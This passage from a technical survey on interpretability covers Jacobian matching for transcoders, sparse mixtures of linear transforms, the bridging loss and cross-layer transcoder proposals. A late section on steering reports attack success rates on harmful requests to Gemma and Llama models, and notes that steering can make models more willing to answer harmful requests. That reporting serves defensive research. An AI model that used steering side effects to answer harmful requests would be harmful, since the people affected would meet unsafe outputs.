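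$$\mathbb{E}\,\|Dv\|^2 = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_j D_{ij}v_j\Big)^2\Big] = \sum_i\sum_j\sum_k D_{ij}D_{ik}\,\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k] = \sum_{ij} D_{ij}^2 = \|D\|_F^2$$

The third step works because $\mathbb{E}[v_jv_k]$ is 1 when $j = k$ and 0 otherwise, so only the squared entries remain. Olah's formula includes a constant $K$ that corrects for the length of $v$. $K$ is 1 for the vectors used here and $d$ for random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions.

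For example, if $D$ has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 2), the full penalty is 1 + 4 + 0 + 4 = 9. The vector (1, 1) gives $Dv = (3, 2)$ and an estimate of 13, while (1, −1) gives (−1, −2) and an estimate of 5. These average to 9. A single estimate can be far from the full penalty, but training averages over many tokens and steps, and backpropagation computes each estimate without computing either full Jacobian.

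The vector $Dv$ is also the difference between the two layers' responses to a tiny change in their input along $v$. Jacobian matching therefore trains on a perturbation test of one layer, using an infinitesimal change in a random direction. It weights all input directions equally, as random perturbations do. Drawing $v$ from differences between real activations would instead concentrate the penalty on directions that occur when the network processes text.

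Olah tried the penalty on the absolute-value layer, where a repeated data point had led a transcoder to memorize an input that the layer did not treat specially. On that data point, the layer's Jacobian for the three nonzero inputs is a 3 × 3 identity matrix. The memorizing feature's Jacobian, with the weights used earlier, is a 3 × 3 block of ones. The reconstruction error is zero, but the six wrong entries add a penalty of 6. Including the penalty in the loss eliminated the memorizing feature, but the features for those three inputs stayed slightly rotated.

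This is an easy case for the method because the layer consists of a few independent ReLU neurons. A transcoder can copy them exactly, which gives perfect outputs, few active features and a perfect Jacobian. For a real MLP these goals conflict, and Olah does not present the penalty as the ideal remedy.

### Fake slopes

A transcoder can satisfy the penalty by manipulating its slopes. Olah observed features with large weights, and therefore large slopes, but biases so negative that the features were barely active. Such features add little to a sparsity penalty on activation strength. Researchers who study adversarial attacks call the same trick gradient masking.

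The table compares three features that each contribute a slope of 1 when the input along their encoder direction is 1. Strength is the activation times the decoder length. The tanh column uses a constant of 4, taken from one of Shabalin and Piotrowski's training pipelines.

| Input weight, bias, decoder length | Strength | Cost with an L1 penalty | Cost with a tanh penalty | Fall in input that switches it off |
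|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10, −9, 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.1 |
| 100, −99.99, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |

The last feature has the right slope and incurs almost no penalty, but it switches off if the input falls by 0.01%, so it would not respond to a perturbation of ordinary size in that direction.

Olah reports that a tanh penalty helps significantly because it comes closer to counting active features. That fits the middle row of the table, where tanh nearly quadruples the penalty, though the most extreme fakes still receive small penalties. Olah also suggests penalizing each active feature's contribution to the Jacobian, which is the product of the lengths of its encoder and decoder vectors. All three features would then receive a penalty of 1.

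Even a genuine match of slopes misses the jumps of JumpReLU features that are just below their thresholds. A penalty that compared responses to finite perturbations of realistic size would include these jumps.

### Why a perfect match may be the wrong goal

Superposition is a reason not to push the penalty to zero. On Olah's account, it adds weak directions to the Jacobian that a clean feature rightly leaves out. Suppose a concept has nine weak directions, each 0.3 times as strong as the main one. A transcoder with a single clean feature would still have a penalty of $9 \times 0.3^2 = 0.81$, which is 45% of the Jacobian's total squared size. Removing this penalty would take nine more active features that describe nothing the network is doing on that input.

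How hard to push is therefore a judgment that depends on whether the weak directions matter. If together they produce the damping that causes activation plateaus, a transcoder without them would respond too strongly to diffuse perturbations.

Measurements on real models show how far a transcoder could go. Shabalin and Piotrowski computed, for Gemma 3 models, the highest Jacobian cosine that any matrix of rank $L_0$ could reach:

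$$\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \le L_0}\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the Jacobian's singular values, largest first. The most active neurons, which outscore the transcoders in late layers, get most of the way to this ceiling with the same number of active units. A Jacobian penalty could therefore improve current transcoders somewhat without activating more features. But a transcoder may not reach the neurons' score, because each of its features has a fixed encoder vector, whereas the neurons in these models multiply two projections of the input, so the direction to which a neuron is most sensitive changes with the input.

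Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried a less compute-intensive way to bring transcoders closer to the neurons. They initialized each feature's encoder vector to a randomly chosen neuron direction plus 10% noise and the decoder to zero, then trained as usual on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine above 0.5 with some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. Training reached the same loss faster and left fewer features permanently inactive.

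Because features that copy neurons account for nearly all of a transcoder's match in slopes, this might improve its responses too. But much of the alignment could come from the starting weights. In the same TopK pipeline with random starting weights, features that did not copy neurons kept a median cosine of 0.48 with their starting direction, so features that start at neurons may stay there. Shabalin and Piotrowski say it is unclear whether the transcoders they trained decompose the computation faithfully.

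### Sparse mixtures of linear transforms

A different approach is to change what a replacement layer is made of. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replace the MLP with a sparse mixture of linear transforms (MOLT):

$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi(e_t \cdot x - b_t)\,(U_t V_t\, x)$$

Each transform $t$ has a vector $e_t$ and a threshold $b_t$ that determine, through the activation function $\phi$, when it is active and how strongly. An active transform multiplies the input by the matrix $U_tV_t$ and adds the result to the output. The vector a transform writes therefore depends on the input, whereas a transcoder feature always writes the same vector.

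Addition shows why a MOLT could be closer than a transcoder to what networks do. Transcoders split addition into many lookup-table features, such as one for "6 + 9 ends in 5". Other research suggests that models arrange numbers geometrically, so that simple transformations can do arithmetic. Barez and colleagues give the example of modular addition, which a MOLT could represent with one learned rotation instead of a whole table of features.

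The design also raises the limit on the Jacobian's rank. In a transcoder, each active feature adds an outer product of rank 1, so the total rank is at most L0. For a MOLT, the product rule gives

$$J_{\text{MOLT}} = \sum_{t\ \text{active}} U_t\big(g_t V_t + g_t'\,(V_t x)\, e_t^{\top}\big)$$

where $g_t$ is the transform's activation and $g_t'$ the slope of $\phi$. Each term has rank at most $r_t$, the number of columns of $U_t$. Sixty active features can therefore respond in at most 60 independent directions, while sixty active transforms of rank 32 could respond in 1,920, if the residual stream is that wide.

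Lindsey, Chen and colleagues got the best results by mixing ranks, with two transforms of rank 256, four of rank 128, eight of rank 64 and sixteen of rank 32 for every one of rank 512. A transform of rank $r$ needs about as many parameters as $r$ transcoder features, so a MOLT with this mix and as many parameters as 10 million features has only about 120,000 transforms.

Lindsey, Chen and colleagues trained MOLTs and transcoders on the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku. With equal numbers of parameters and equal L0, the MOLTs had significantly lower reconstruction error. The smallest MOLTs did better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation (32 times the parameters and 32 times the training steps). The transcoders also seemed to stop improving at the largest scales, though Lindsey, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that poor tuning could be the cause.

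Lindsey, Chen and colleagues measured Jacobian cosine similarity on the 18-layer model from the circuit-tracing work. At equal L0, MOLTs had substantially higher similarity than transcoders, and their similarity was more stable with scale. The researchers attribute the advantage to the MOLTs' higher rank.

Comparing transforms with features at equal L0 favors the transforms, because an active transform of rank 512 does far more than an active feature. The higher-rank transforms are also active more often, which widens the difference. Comparing the two at the same total active rank would show whether transforms fit the MLP better or only use more directions for each token.

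Independent evidence also suggests that MLPs have a structure of this kind. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) trained small replacements for a middle layer of several pretrained models, including the 410-million-parameter Pythia. Sparse mixtures of experts, which activate a few sub-networks for each input, approximated these layers well with far fewer active parameters than the originals. The experiments measured how closely the layers' outputs matched but did not test how the layers respond to changes.

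MOLTs could still respond inaccurately to large changes in the input. If $\phi$ is a ReLU, the output is a product of two quantities that both grow with the input, so doubling an input far above the threshold multiplies the output by about four, while the output of an MLP with ReLU neurons would only double. The neurons in the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models also multiply two projections, so the mismatch should be smaller for those models. A Jacobian measured at the prompt would not reveal the difference.

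MOLTs are harder to interpret, however, because a transform has no fixed decoder vector, so an analyst cannot label it by what it writes. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues train sparse autoencoders before and after the layer to supply the features, and mark each edge of the attribution graph with the transforms that carried it. The analyst therefore has to interpret the transforms as well as the features.

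The conditions under which transforms activate are about as easy to interpret as those of transcoder features. One high-rank transform, for instance, is active on Spanish text. What the transforms do is less clear, and their strongest feature-to-feature connections were hard to interpret outside a particular prompt. Within attribution graphs, some transforms performed recognizable operations, but transforms that respond to words such as "is" or "Assistant" carried many edges for no obvious reason. Others added nothing to the explanation, such as a "France" transform that carried the edge from a "France" feature to a "Paris" feature. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues call the resulting graphs somewhat more unwieldy and do not yet consider MOLTs strictly preferable.

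### The bridging loss

Jacobian matching and MOLTs deal with one layer at a time, but the worst disagreements build up over many layers. The bridging loss trains all the layers together by running part of the computation in one model and the rest in the other.

The idea comes from Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They train transformers in which nearly all weights are zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. To explain an existing dense model, they train a sparse one along with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. They run hybrids that switch from one model to the other partway through, and train the sparse model so that the hybrids' predictions stay close to the dense model's.

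Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) applied the loss to transcoders in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, to study what reasoning training changes inside a model. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version of it that had learned from DeepSeek-R1 to reason at length. In each of the reasoning model's 28 layers, they replaced the MLP with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MLP plus a transcoder of 8,192 features, so the transcoders had to learn only the difference between the two models' MLPs.

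Let $h_\ell$ be the reasoning model's residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $\hat h_\ell$ the replacement model's. Let $F_\ell$ and $\hat F_\ell$ stand for all the layers after $\ell$ in each model, and $y$ for the reasoning model's next-token probabilities. The bridging loss is

$$\sum_\ell \text{KL}\big(y,\, F_\ell(\hat h_\ell)\big) + \sum_\ell \text{KL}\big(y,\, \hat F_\ell(h_\ell)\big)$$

The first sum passes the replacement's activations to the original's remaining layers, and the second does the reverse. With 28 layers there are $2^{28}$, or about 268 million, ways to mix original and replaced layers, and these sums cover only those with a single switch. To save computation, Hu and colleagues pick one switching layer at random for each training step. They also add loss terms for the final predictions, the hidden states at every layer and sparsity.

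Their evaluation uses similar hybrids, replacing the first $k$ layers, the last $k$ layers or a single layer, and measures how much the predictions change. With the bridging loss, every partial replacement diverged less from the original than the full replacement did. When they trained a model without the loss, its hidden states stayed very close to the original's, but its predictions under partial replacement diverged considerably more. The increase was largest when they replaced the last $k$ layers.

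Low hidden-state error alone therefore did not make the layers interchangeable. A plausible reason the final layers failed is that, without the loss, a late transcoder trains only on states produced by earlier replaced layers, so it can learn to cancel their errors. In a hybrid with original early layers, those errors are absent and the correction introduces a new error. Hidden-state error also measures only the size of a deviation, and even a small deviation can have a large effect if the later layers are sensitive to its direction.

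Partial replacement resembles a perturbation test in which the small difference between the two hidden states, $\hat h_\ell - h_\ell$, is the perturbation. In response, the original's output changes from $F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to $F_\ell(\hat h_\ell)$, and the replacement's changes from $\hat F_\ell(h_\ell)$ to $\hat F_\ell(\hat h_\ell)$. The bridging loss and the loss on final predictions push all of these outputs towards the original's prediction, so both responses shrink towards zero.

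The only perturbations in this training are the replacement model's own errors, and the correct response to them is always no change. The replacement could do well by confining its errors to directions that the original ignores, without learning how the original reacts when "Texas" is changed to "California". Inserting a hidden state from a different prompt into both models, as in an interchange intervention, would test whether it had learned this.

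The transcoders in this study also had less to compute than usual, because the older model's MLPs did most of the computation. They averaged between 0.1 and 10 active features per token, compared with 20 to 200 for typical transcoders that replace a whole MLP. The finding that errors did not accumulate across layers may therefore not hold for full replacement models.

Hu and colleagues tested one intervention in both models, targeting about 5,600 features they had identified behind hesitation words such as "wait". Removing these features from the replacement model shortened its responses by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the reasoning model also shortened its responses, with a slight loss of accuracy. The two models thus agreed on the main effect, but response length is a much coarser measure than the similarity of whole response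 vectors.

### Proposed changes to cross-layer transcoders

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) have a problem of their own because features in early layers can write the results of later steps directly. The paper that demonstrated this with the XOR network proposed several changes to training but tested none of them systematically.

They think the most promising change is to penalize a feature's decoder vectors separately for each layer. This would remove the penalty advantage of writing to many layers, so a feature that wrote equally long vectors to nine layers would be penalized as much as nine single-layer features.

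A reader of their post reported trying this on CLTs for Qwen 3. It made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers, but it widened the range of decoder lengths, which made the constant inside the tanh penalty harder to set. The reader suggested adding a term that penalizes decoder lengths directly.

The weak result may be due to the tanh in the penalty, which levels off for strong features. Suppose a feature's strength, times the constant, is 2 at one layer, and the feature starts to write an equally long vector to a second layer. The old penalty rises by 0.03 and the separate one by 0.035. For a weak feature that starts at 0.5, the old penalty rises by 0.15 and the separate one by 0.30. Separate penalties therefore discourage shortcuts by weak features more than the old penalty does, but make little difference for strong ones. The trial was informal and measured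 where features are active, not whether the CLT responded more like the model.

Another proposal is to limit how many layers a feature may write to, for example the next five. Training would also take less compute. A full CLT for an 80-layer model needs a decoder for each of 3,240 pairs of layers, while a five-layer window needs about 400. The window would rule out the longest shortcuts, but features could still skip steps inside it, and shortcuts in successive windows could form a chain. The window would not have prevented the shortcut in the XOR network, which skips a single layer.

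The researchers also considered penalizing large differences in the number of active features between layers, but this could force a CLT to learn spurious features for a layer that does little. Finally, they suggested rewarding features whose activations track the neurons in each layer. That would encourage the CLT to represent intermediate steps, but it would also favour features that resemble neurons, which transcoders were meant to improve on.

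### Training on interventions in real language models

There seem to be no published numbers for Jacobian matching in a real language model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, a July 2026 review, still lists the method as a proposed solution. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (Farnik, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) did train on Jacobians in language models, but to make the connections between features sparse. Its method penalizes the Jacobian between the features going into a model component and those coming out, so that each output feature depends on few input features. It does not compare these connections with the original's slopes.

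The closest work on perturbed models is *STR* (September 2026), in which Yu, Liu and colleagues trained transcoders while intervening on them. The paper is about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to strengthen a behaviour. Steering often has side effects. For example, a vector that makes a model more willing to accept correction can also make it more willing to answer harmful requests.

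Yu and colleagues replace the MLP at the steered layer with a transcoder and train it together with a temporary steering vector. The loss has three parts:

- with steering on, the model should show the desired behaviour;
- with steering on, its answers to harmful requests should match those of the original model without steering;
- with steering off, its predictions should match the original's.

They then discard the temporary vector, freeze the transcoder and fit ordinary steering vectors to it.

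They tested the result on 1,073 harmful requests from three datasets not used in training. With steering vectors fitted only to the desired behaviour, attacks succeeded on 42.46% of requests to the original Gemma-3-4B and 14.42% of requests to the version with the transcoder. For Gemma-3-12B, the attack success rate fell from 34.97% to 12.91%. The rate also fell for Llama-3.1-8B, and the score for the desired behaviour rose from 74.10% to 84.73%.

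These transcoders learned to respond differently from the original, because the aim was to remove a reaction that the original has when steered. The results are relevant here only as evidence that training can shape how a transcoder reacts to interventions, in models of up to 12 billion parameters and on requests outside the training data.

The same procedure could train for agreement if its target were the original model's response to the same perturbation. Researchers would minimize the NMSE between the two models' responses at each later layer. Unlike a Jacobian penalty on single layers, this would cover perturbations of realistic size and errors that build up over several layers. It would require an extra run of both models for every perturbed example. It would also make the perturbation test a training target, and the fake slopes in Olah's experiments show how a transcoder can meet such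 a target without the intended mechanism. The evaluation would therefore need kinds and sizes of perturbation not used in training.
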